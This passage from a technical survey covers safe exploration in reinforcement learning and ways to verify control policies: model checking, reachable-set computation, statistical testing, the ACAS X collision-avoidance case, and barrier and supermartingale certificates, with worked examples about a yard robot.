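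- It can travel between states of a safe set reasonably quickly, because it may have to go elsewhere to gather information.
- Possible transitions have a smallest probability, and the number of suboptimal steps may grow as this probability shrinks.

ASE first plans an optimistic route, the one that would be best if everything still uncertain turned out well. It follows the route only if it can show that the route stays safe. Otherwise, it tries analogous actions to find out whether the route is safe. ASE adds an action to the safe set only if the learner can return from it to the initial set with probability one and without meeting danger on the way. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel had already required that the learner be able to return to the start.

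This condition excludes what Roderick and colleagues call "safe islands". The traffic island in the yard is one, because the robot could not get back from it safely. The robot must stay away from the island, even if it would be the best place to work.

Roderick and colleagues proved that ASE is both safe throughout training and near-optimal in the PAC sense. They describe it as the first algorithm with both guarantees in environments with unknown random transitions. In tests on two small illustrative MDPs, it was either safer than existing PAC methods or needed less data, and it also outperformed versions of existing methods modified for safety. These tests are too small to show much about how the method would scale. The bounds on differences are also hard to obtain for a real machine. If wind affects only the high wire, practice near the ground gives false confidence, and the proof no longer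 applies.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the same principle of return to systems with uncertain dynamics. The learner keeps a set of all dynamics that fit its data. It carries out a plan only if, under all of them, the system stays safe and ends in a known safe set. New data rule out some of the dynamics, which allows more plans. After a finite number of rounds, the learner has explored enough to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. It cannot discover safe behaviour that is separated from its starting set by possibly unsafe behaviour, and no other algorithm could guarantee to do so.

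### Zero violation in recent results

Two theorems from late 2026 give guarantees for exploration without violations, but both define safety for a policy instead of a single run. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a policy's expected cost. During an initial estimation phase, the learner's policies may exceed this limit by a bounded amount. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every later exploration policy and the final policy stay within the limit. The length of the estimation phase grows with the fourth power of the horizon and the square of the number of states.

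*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy the learner tries, including those in the early phase, keeps a positive margin on every constraint. Each update can use up at most half of the lower confidence bound on the margin, and a barrier term pushes the policy back when a margin becomes small. The probability of success is at least $1 - T\delta$ for $T$ iterations, so an overall failure probability of 1% over 1,000 iterations requires $\delta = 0.00001$.

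This is the stronger of the two guarantees about exploration, since it covers training from the start. It is still weaker than the guarantee from Roderick and colleagues, because a robot that explored only with the Edge route could enter the lane in half of its runs and still stay within a limit on expected unsafe steps throughout training.

Other researchers don't rely on a theorem. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy in simulation, where crashes do no harm. A second policy then explores, and the safety policy takes over whenever its own estimates suggest that it might soon be unable to prevent a failure. They tested this on a balancing task and a simulated drone, both of which have states from which failure is unavoidable, and report that the learner reached a substantial share of its goals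 with very few mistakes.

They also say that a theoretical guarantee would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy. Their method assumes that the same physical laws apply everywhere, so a drone that can recover in one place can recover in another. This resembles the analogies of Roderick and colleagues, but without a bound on how wrong the analogy can be.

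### Which knowledge is reasonable to assume

The dispute is about what to add to the data, since no one in it claims that data alone can guarantee an unbounded region goal in an arbitrary environment. A deadline cannot be false, because it is a choice about the goal, not a claim about the world. Its only possible fault is being too short, and a robot that works for years may need a horizon of many millions of steps.

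The other additions are claims about the world, which data can refute more easily than confirm. A single rare event can show that a supposed smallest probability was too high or that a list of possible next states was incomplete, but no number of uneventful steps can show that either is correct. Such claims are most convincing when they come from physics or design, such as a barrier that a forklift cannot cross, and least convincing when someone chose a number because the proof needed one.

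## Checking a policy by model checking, set propagation and test runs

An engineer can check how often a fixed policy fails to meet the region goal, however the policy was produced. Model checking solves equations on a finite model of the system. Set propagation computes a set that contains every state a continuous system can reach. Testing counts the failures in a sample of runs.

### From a policy to a system of equations

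A fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. The probability of meeting a reach or reach-avoid goal can then be found by solving a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each state where the outcome is still undecided.

Suppose the yard robot's policy can lead through three such states. From the gate, the robot moves on to the path with probability 0.9 and drifts onto the verge beside the forklift lane with probability 0.1. From the path, it reaches the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise has to return to the gate. From the verge, it reaches the dock with probability 0.5, returns to the gate with probability 0.4 and slides into the lane with probability 0.1. The probabilities of reaching the dock without entering the lane satisfy

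$$x_{\text{gate}} = 0.9\,x_{\text{path}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{verge}}, \qquad x_{\text{path}} = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_{\text{gate}}, \qquad x_{\text{verge}} = 0.5 + 0.4\,x_{\text{gate}}.$$

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives $x_{\text{gate}} = 0.77 + 0.22\,x_{\text{gate}}$, so $x_{\text{gate}} = 0.77/0.78 = 0.987$. The other values are 0.997 for the path and 0.895 for the verge. A run ends at the dock or in the lane with probability 1, so a robot at the gate has a 1.3% chance of entering the lane.

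The equations have only one solution if the checker first assigns 0 to every state, such as the depot under Parked, from which the robot can't reach the target. Goals in temporal logic give the same kind of equations after the checker combines the chain with an automaton.

The same chain can also be used to check properties that the policy's designer never considered. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best policy wins with probability 0.631. Under that policy, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, and a policy chosen for picking the cherries raises this to 0.912.

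### When to stop iterating

For large models, checkers usually approximate the solution by value iteration, which starts from 0 and repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand sides. In the yard example, the value for the gate is 0.770 after two rounds, 0.939 after four and 0.985 after eight, approaching 0.987 from below.

It is hard to know when to stop iterating. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), model checkers typically stop when two successive rounds differ by less than the desired accuracy, but this rule fails on practical benchmarks as well as invented ones.

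The failure can hide a serious danger. Suppose that at each step a robot reaches the dock with probability 0.0000006, enters the lane with probability 0.0000004, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true probability of ever entering the lane is 0.4. The first round of value iteration changes the estimate from 0 to 0.0000004. With an accuracy setting of 0.000001, the checker stops there and reports that the robot almost never enters the lane.

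Discounted problems don't have this difficulty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a valid rule for a discount factor $\gamma$: if one more round changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, then every value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Without discounting, the rule is useless because $1-\gamma$ is zero.

Interval iteration solves the problem by also computing an upper bound, which starts at 1 instead of 0 and comes down towards the true value. After eight rounds in the yard example, the bounds for the gate are 0.9849 and 0.9872. In the slow example, the upper bound is still almost 1 after the first round, so the checker continues. It needs about 14 million rounds to bring the bounds within one millionth of each other.

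*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier, when two groups independently discovered this one. The checker must first remove any loops in which the robot can circulate forever among a group of states, because they can hold the upper bound at 1.

Later variants aim to reach sound bounds faster. Sound value iteration computes the probability that a run is still undecided after $k$ steps and uses it to bound the error in the lower estimate. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and checks the guess. If the check fails, the method tries again with more precision.

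Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that these methods can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas linear programming takes polynomial time. After comparing implementations on three sets of benchmarks, they still recommend value iteration, including the optimistic variant, as a sensible default.

Rounding errors can also invalidate a bound. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this by controlling the rounding and formally proving the program correct. The program is still fast enough to compete with ordinary implementations.

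With infinitely many states, the two bounds may never meet. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number could be a backlog of parcels that starts at 1 and, at each step, grows by one with probability 2/3 or shrinks by one with probability 1/3. The backlog reaches 0 with probability 1/2. But because it can reach 0 from any size, no finite number of steps can rule out that it will do so later. The lower bound therefore approaches 1/2 while the upper bound stays at 1.

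### Tools and the size of models

The two main model-checking tools are PRISM and Storm, according to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025). In *UMB* (2026), Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues introduce a common file format that PRISM, Storm and a third tool, mcsta, now support. They explain that the tools usually list every state and transition in memory.

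The practical limit on model size therefore depends on memory, not on a fixed number of states. A model with four variables, 100 values per variable and ten transitions per state has a billion transitions, which take up 16 gigabytes if each needs 16 bytes. Adding a fifth variable raises this to 1.6 terabytes.

Some models compress well. The full board game has 22,469 states, and Storm can shrink the model by 95% by merging states that behave identically. A decision diagram, which stores repeated patterns only once, represents the game's 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. These savings depend on regularities in the model, so they don't solve the general problem of state-space growth.

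Continuous systems need an additional step that divides their states into finitely many regions. *Filter-Based Abstractions for Safe Planning of Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) did this for systems with six state variables and noisy sensors. The resulting models had tens of thousands of states and millions of transitions.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

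A model checker's result depends on the probabilities in the model, which may be wrong. An interval MDP replaces each probability with a range and represents every MDP whose probabilities lie in those ranges and sum to 1. A robust calculation assumes the least favourable of these probabilities, so in each round it gives as much probability as the ranges allow to the next states with the lowest values.

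Suppose the robot on the verge slides into the lane with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, reaches the dock with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and returns to the gate with probability 0.4 as before. Its reach-avoid probability from the gate is then between 0.981 and 0.994. The chance of entering the lane is three times as high at the lower end of this range as at the upper end.

Small errors can matter much more when they recur. In the board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die outcome vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best winning probability, which had been 0.63, could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80. The game lasts more than 20 rounds on average, so a slight bias in the die has many chances to affect the result.

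Badings and colleagues use the ranges to cover numerical errors in calculating the probabilities. Engineers can also derive the ranges from data. In either case, the guarantee does not hold if a true probability lies outside its range.

### Enclosing every reachable state

A neural network that controls a drone works with continuous positions and speeds, so the drone's states do not form a finite list. Set propagation follows only the states that the drone can reach, so it does not have to divide the whole state space into cells.

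The calculation starts with a set that contains every permitted starting state, such as a box of positions and speeds. It bounds the commands that the network could give anywhere in the box, then bounds where the drone could be by the next command. It then repeats both steps from the resulting set. Each set may be too large, but it can't leave out a reachable state.

If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, every run avoids it up to the horizon. If the set at some step lies inside the target, every run is in the target at that step. An overlap with the unsafe region doesn't prove that a run can enter it, because the overlap may contain only states the drone can't reach.

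The sets tend to grow because the calculation does not keep all the relationships between quantities. Suppose a robot is at distance $x$ from the middle of a path, and its controller changes $x$ by $-0.1x$ at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, its true range shrinks by a tenth per step, to ±0.005 after 50 steps. But a simple calculation might keep only the separate ranges of $x$ (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.1 to 0.1). It must then include the case of a robot at 1 that moves outwards by 0.1, so the calculated range grows by a tenth per step and reaches ±117 after 50.

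Better tools keep formulas that link the commands to the state, which prevents much of this growth. They still have to approximate the network and the drone's motion, and the error from each approximation carries over to the next step. Dividing the starting set into smaller boxes makes the approximations more accurate, but dividing each of six variables into eight parts gives 262,144 boxes.

### Results of the 2026 verification competition

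ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural-network controllers. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part. The 12 benchmarks had up to 12 state variables each and contained 23 problems in total. Between them, the tools settled 21 of these problems, proving that the controller met the goal in 14 and finding a violation in seven.

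The table gives a selection of results and computing times.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor settles at an altitude | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
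| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Airplane stays within limits for 2 s | 12 | Violated, 7 s | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 2 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 s | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The spacecraft problem has only four, but the speed limit depends on the distance from the other craft, and CORA's enclosure "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable. The other unsettled problem is balancing a pole on a cart. The controller acts 50 times per second and has to hold the pole almost perfectly still after eight seconds, so errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. CORA proved the goal only after the range of every starting variable was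 reduced to 40% of its original size.

Results on the two obstacle problems suggest that designers can make a controller easier to check by training it with whole sets of possible states instead of single points. After this robust training, CORA needed two seconds instead of nearly seven minutes.

These proofs cover infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do, but the networks had at most 1,000 neurons, the horizons ranged from less than a second to 40 seconds, and most starting sets were small. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of settled problems hardly changed.

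The proofs also depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a pendulum's controller meets its goal when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax modelled the same controller as updating continuously and found a violation.

### What 3,000 successful runs establish

Testing needs neither equations for the system nor access to the inside of the network. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For $n$ runs without a failure, the bound at the same confidence level is about $3/n$.

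Test runs give strong evidence against common failures. With 95% confidence, 299 successful runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which is the rate at which Shortcut enters the lane. But a bound of 0.1% still allows 100 failures in 100,000 deliveries, and tighter bounds soon require an impractical number of runs. A bound of one in a million takes three million successful runs.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled. If the yard manager changes the forklift timetable, the earlier runs provide little evidence about the new one. Runs can also be less independent than they look. If the robot makes 100 runs on each of 30 days, the tests sample only 30 days' weather. They then show with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of days have weather that would always make the robot fail.

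The bound also doesn't extend beyond the length of the tested runs. If each of the 3,000 runs lasts 200 steps and the risk per step is constant, the tests bound that risk at about 0.000005. A robot whose risk equals this bound has a 99% chance of failing within a million steps. If the risk rises with time, as when brakes wear out, short runs may not reveal the increase.

### Sampling rare failures

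Rare-event sampling makes failures more frequent in a simulator and then corrects the estimated failure probability for the change. Suppose the robot enters the lane only if its wheels slip three times in a row, each time with probability 0.01. The failure probability is one in a million, so 3,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly show no failures.

Importance sampling could raise the probability of a slip to 0.5. One run in eight would then fail, and each failure would count as $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$ of a failure. The average over all runs would be 0.000008/8, again one in a million. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 8% of this estimate. Ordinary sampling would need over 140 million runs for the same accuracy.

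Another method, splitting, saves the state whenever a run comes closer to failure and starts many new runs from that state. In the example, it would estimate the chance of a first slip, a second slip after the first, and a third after the second, then multiply the three chances.

Both methods need a simulator, and importance sampling also requires knowing how its changes affect the probability of each run. They work best when the engineer already knows roughly how failures happen. If the robot can also enter the lane because a sensor fails, a simulation that only makes slips more frequent may rarely or never produce such a failure, and its estimate will look precise but be too low.

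### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. It replaces an older system created after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked a version still under development.

The unsafe region is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. They then used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores, and the system picks the advice with the highest score. Because the penalties are added together, the policy accepts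 some risk of a near collision in exchange for fewer alerts.

Jeannin and colleagues did not use this MDP to check the table. They built a separate hybrid model, which combines discrete advice with continuous flight, and worked out where each piece of advice is safe. For advice to climb, they considered the lowest path that a pilot could fly while obeying. Let $h_n(t)$ be the aircraft's height on this path at time $t$, $r$ the present horizontal distance, $r_v$ the closing speed and $h$ the other aircraft's height, with heights measured relative to the other aircraft's vertical motion. Advice to climb is safe if, at every $t \ge 0$,

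$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h - h_n(t) < -100.$$

Then either the two aircraft are far enough apart horizontally or the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the path. An obedient pilot may fly higher than this path but never lower, so the condition covers every permitted response. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They also proved that the condition is equivalent to a set of explicit formulas, which a computer can check quickly in any state.

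They then compared these safe regions with the advice in the table, which stores scores for more than 648 billion states. The comparison took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. They counted a state as a discrepancy if the table's advice failed the safety condition there but some other advice would have met it.

The strictest condition required the first piece of advice to prevent a near collision even if the system never changed it. Among about 196 billion states with no earlier alert, roughly 15 billion were discrepancies. Many were harmless when the researchers ran them on the full system, because later advice resolved the conflict. ACAS X often deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary.

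Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second condition, which advice satisfies if a later instruction can still correct it. This reduced the discrepancies to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of these are dangerous either, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

One discrepancy under the strict condition shows how advice can create a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet above it, descends at 1,500 feet per minute. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both continue, the first will be about 560 feet above the second when they meet. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft will be only about 30 feet apart vertically, unless the system changes its advice in time.

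The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour through simulation and was correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues also turned discrepancies under the second condition into short test encounters and shared them with the designers.

The comparison tested the table very thoroughly but did not prove that ACAS X is safe. It covered the stored states but not those in between, for which the system interpolates scores. It also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continued the work by modelling encounters as games.

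### Which check each camp trusts

Supporters of all three approaches have worked on ACAS X. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking to an MDP based on the one underlying the system. This method computes the probability of a bad event over all runs of a model, however rare the event is. Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis inherits the MDP's simplifications, including its division of continuous flight into steps, and that engineers have to repeat the analysis for every new version.

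Other teams simulated large numbers of encounters, some based on recorded flights. Testers trust simulation because it can include realistic details that would make a proof impossible. Jeannin and colleagues accept that advantage but note that the simulations cover only finitely many cases and give no formal guarantee.

Researchers who enclose reachable states or prove regions safe aim to cover every case between the samples. Jeannin and colleagues add that their regions don't depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for later versions. The tradeoff is a simpler model of flight. In their account of the same project, Kouskoulas, Gardner and colleagues observe that companies rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind.

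The methods are most useful together. One of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks is a neural-network version of ACAS X, with eight problems that differ in the aircraft's initial rate of descent and the pilot's response. CROWN-Reach found violations in five of them by random simulation, in at most 0.2 seconds each. In the other three, it computed sets containing every reachable state and proved that no near collision can occur during the benchmark's ten steps.

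## Proving the goal with barrier functions and supermartingales

A certificate is a function on states that proves a region goal for a given policy. Each of its conditions concerns at most one step from one state, so a certificate can cover every run without anyone following the runs. A certificate may be hard to find, but one that passes its check is valid even if it came from a guess or a poor training run.

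### Barrier certificates for systems without noise

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, trace barrier certificates to work by Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004. For a system without randomness, let $f(s)$ be the next state under the policy. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ with

$$B(s) \le 0 \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B(s) > 0 \text{ at every unsafe state}, \qquad B(f(s)) \le B(s) \text{ at every state}.$$

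Every run starts with $B$ at or below zero, and $B$ never rises, so no run can enter the unsafe region. Control barrier functions use a similar condition before the policy is fixed, so they require only that some action satisfies it.

A simple certificate proves that the earlier robot is safe, even though a crude set calculation made its range appear to grow without limit. The robot's controller changes its distance $x$ from the middle of a path by $-0.1x$ at every step. Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1, and the forklift lane begins 2 metres from the middle. The function $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ is at most 0 at the start and at least 3 in the lane. Each step multiplies $x^2$ by 0.81, so $B$ never rises and the robot cannot enter the lane over any horizon.

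### Bounding the risk in a noisy system

Noise can push almost any function upwards in some runs. The usual remedy is to require only that the function does not rise on average, which makes its value along a run a supermartingale. For an unsafe region $U$, the conditions are

$$V(s) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \text{ for } s \in U, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) \text{ for } s \notin U.$$

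Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then gives

$$\Pr(\text{a run from } s_0 \text{ ever enters } U) \le V(s_0).$$

To see why, suppose each run stops when it enters $U$. The average of $V$ over all runs then never exceeds its starting value $V(s_0)$. $V$ is at least 1 on every run that has entered $U$ and is never negative on the others, so the share of runs that have entered $U$ is at most $V(s_0)$, however long the runs continue.

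Suppose a robot's position is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step it moves up by one with probability 0.4 and down by one with probability 0.6. Position 10 is unsafe, position 0 is the target, and the run stops at either. Let

$$V(x) = \frac{1.5^x}{1.5^{10}}.$$

This function is 1 at position 10. A step up multiplies it by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so its expected value after a step equals its present value, because $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1$. All the conditions hold, so the risk from position 2 is at most $1/1.5^8$, or 3.9%.

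The exact risk is 2.2%. The bound is higher because $V$ is 0.017 at the target, where the risk is zero. The function $(1.5^x - 1)/(1.5^{10} - 1)$ is zero at the target and gives the exact risk. The simpler function $x/10$ also meets the conditions, since $x$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, but it proves only that the risk is at most 20%. A valid certificate never understates the risk, but it can greatly overstate it.

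*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) uses a classical theorem that also covers the converse. If a policy's risk is at most 1%, some function proves it, because the true probability of ever entering $U$ satisfies all the conditions, but the theorem does not make that function easy to find.

Certificates can also solve problems with infinitely many states. In the earlier example of a parcel backlog that grows with probability 2/3 and shrinks with probability 1/3, interval iteration could not lower its upper bound on the probability of reaching zero. The function $V(n) = (1/2)^n$ is 1 at zero, and its expected value stays the same after each step because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 1$. A backlog of one parcel therefore reaches zero with probability at most $V(1) = 1/2$, which is the exact probability.

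### Proving that the system arrives

A bound on risk does not prove arrival, since a parked robot has no risk at all. Arrival needs a ranking function $h \ge 0$ that falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s] \le h(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every safe state outside the target}.$$

Because $h$ cannot fall below zero, the run must reach the target or leave the safe region, which takes at most $h(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. For the walk, $h(x) = x$ works with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so a run from position 2 ends within 10 steps on average (the exact average is 8.9). Together with the 3.9% bound on risk, this proves that the robot reaches 0 before 10 with probability at least 96.1%.

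Cao and colleagues criticize the standard version of this pair for proving more than is needed. It requires $V$ not to rise at target states either, so it bounds the risk of ever leaving the safe region, even after reaching the target. If the walk could move up again from 0 instead of stopping there, it would eventually reach 10 with probability one. No $V$ could then prove a risk below 100%, even though 97.8% of runs would reach 0 before 10. The same problem arises whenever normally distributed noise acts on a system with a bounded safe region.

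### Reach-avoid certificates

In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee combined the two proofs in a single function, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove success with probability at least $p$, it must satisfy

$$V \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V \le 1 \text{ at the start}, \qquad V \ge \frac{1}{1-p} \text{ at unsafe states},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{outside the target, wherever } V(s) \le \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

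The steady decrease means that eventually either the run reaches the target or $V$ rises to at least $1/(1-p)$. By Ville's inequality, such a rise has probability at most $1-p$.

For the walk from position 2, $V(x) = 1.4^{x-2}$ is 1 at the start and 14.8 at position 10. Each step multiplies it by 0.989 on average, so its expected decrease is at least 0.008 at every position from 1 to 9. The probability of success is therefore at least 93.2%. Raising the base toward 1.5 would bring this bound closer to 96.1%, but at 1.5 the function would no longer decrease on average.

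The method requires a known set of states that the system can never leave, because $V$ is defined only on that set. Cao and colleagues object that many systems have no such set other than the whole state space.

Bai Xue, in a 2024 preprint that they discuss, avoids this assumption. Xue's function $h$ is at least $p$ at the start, at most 0 outside the safe region and at most 1 in the target. At all other states it satisfies

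$$h(s) \le \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s]$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The discounted reach-avoid value from earlier is one such function, with the discount factor as $\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ closer to 1 brings the proof closer to the true probability.

Xue showed that, for a single starting state, if the true success probability is strictly above $p$, some $h$ and $\lambda$ can be used to prove this bound. The condition is therefore essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Cao and colleagues note that whether one function and one $\lambda$ always suffice for a continuous set of starting states is still an open question. Xue also gives an exactly necessary and sufficient condition, without $\lambda$, for systems that almost surely do not remain undecided forever.

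### Learning the certificate with a neural network

For systems with polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate. Each condition becomes a requirement that some polynomial is never negative, and making that polynomial a sum of squares guarantees this. For several of the conditions above, the search becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve.

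Žikelić and colleagues instead train a neural network as the certificate, which also works for other dynamics. Their learner-verifier loop can train the policy at the same time. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a finite sample of states.
2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space, using a grid.
3. If the check fails somewhere, the verifier adds the failing states to the sample, and the learner tries again.

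The verifier checks only finitely many grid points, so it also needs a limit on how fast the expected one-step change in $V$ can vary between them. Let $D(s) = \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] - V(s)$ be this expected change. A Lipschitz constant $K$ for $D$ means that moving the state by a distance $r$ changes $D$ by at most $Kr$. Suppose $K = 10$ and every state lies within 0.005 of a grid point. If $V$ falls by more than 0.05 on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at every state in the surrounding cell. A network that gives a small $K$ is easier to verify because a coarser grid is enough.

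Cao and colleagues compared several conditions on a problem from the 2023 work. The system has two state variables that shrink towards zero under small random disturbances, and it must reach a box around the origin without leaving a larger one. They aimed to prove success with probability at least 0.8, using networks with two hidden layers and at most ten rounds of the loop.

| Condition | 4 neurons per layer | 8 neurons per layer |
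|---|---|---|
| Separate functions for safety for ever and arrival | Failed, 361 s | Failed, 662 s |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, fixed decrease | Failed, 153 s | Proved, 31 s |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, proportional decrease | Failed, 61 s | Proved, 14 s |
| Xue's condition with $\lambda$ | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Two functions from an equation for the exact probability | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 65 s |

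The results support the complaint that proving a system stays safe forever is unnecessarily hard. They also suggest that a less restrictive condition can make up for a smaller network. The running times are a weaker basis for comparison, because the loop's outcome depends heavily on the network's design and on which counterexamples it finds.

Semidefinite programming solved the same problem with a polynomial of degree 4 in under a second. It also solved two other polynomial problems on which the loop failed. It did not apply to the fourth test system, which contained a sine. The loop proved a success probability of 0.6 for that system in 47 to 183 seconds with the last two conditions in the table. All four systems had only two state variables.

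The proportional decrease in the table comes from a later 2023 paper by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues. It requires $V$ to shrink on average by a fixed factor, as $1.4^{x-2}$ does, instead of by a fixed amount. Under the same assumptions, a function that meets either requirement also meets the other with suitable constants.

Proving a high success probability requires a steep $V$ and therefore a very fine grid. For 99.99%, $V$ must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 10,000 in the unsafe region. In 2025, Badings, Koops and colleagues addressed this with logarithmic neural certificates, since the same rise on a logarithmic scale is only from 0 to 9.2.

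### Certificates with a deadline

From position 2, the walk eventually reaches 0 before 10 with probability 97.8%, but it arrives within ten steps in only 76% of runs. The certificates above bound the probability of eventual success, so they cannot prove that a robot meets a deadline.

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate function $R(s,k)$ for each number $k$ of remaining steps. In its simplest form, $R$ is at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in the unsafe region. At other states it is at most 0 when no steps remain, and otherwise

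$$R(s,k) \le \mathbb{E}[R(s',k-1) \mid s].$$

By induction on $k$, $R(s,k)$ is at most the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps without entering the unsafe region. The conditions follow the recursion for that probability but replace its equations with inequalities.

Polynomials cannot meet these conditions well without some slack. Mazouz and colleagues also require $R$ to be non-negative everywhere, so it would have to equal zero throughout the unsafe region. A polynomial that is zero throughout an open region is zero everywhere. They therefore allow small violations $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ and subtract them from the guarantee. If $R(s,H) \ge \gamma$ at every starting state, the proved probability for horizon $H$ is

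$$\gamma - \alpha_H - \sum_{k=1}^{H} \beta_k.$$

Using separate functions multiplies the computation by up to $(H+1)^3$, which is about eight million for the yard's 200 steps. But several simple polynomials can give a tighter bound than one complicated polynomial, so the extra computation can be worthwhile for short horizons.

Mazouz and colleagues also give a version that uses one function for all steps. With no slack and no deadline, it includes the 2023 reach-avoid supermartingale as a special case, through $R = 1 - (1-p)V$. They can optimize a polynomial controller along with its certificate, though this makes the problem harder.

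### When a value function is already a certificate

Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly estimate a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under suitable rewards, this function yields a certificate with little extra work.

Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step in the dock and 0 elsewhere, and stays in the dock once it arrives. If it is certain to arrive in exactly $n$ steps, its value is $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Define

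$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $W$ is 2.97 when the robot is three steps from the dock, 1.99 at two steps, 1 at one step and 0 at the dock. $W$ works as a ranking function because the discounted reward grows as the robot approaches the dock.

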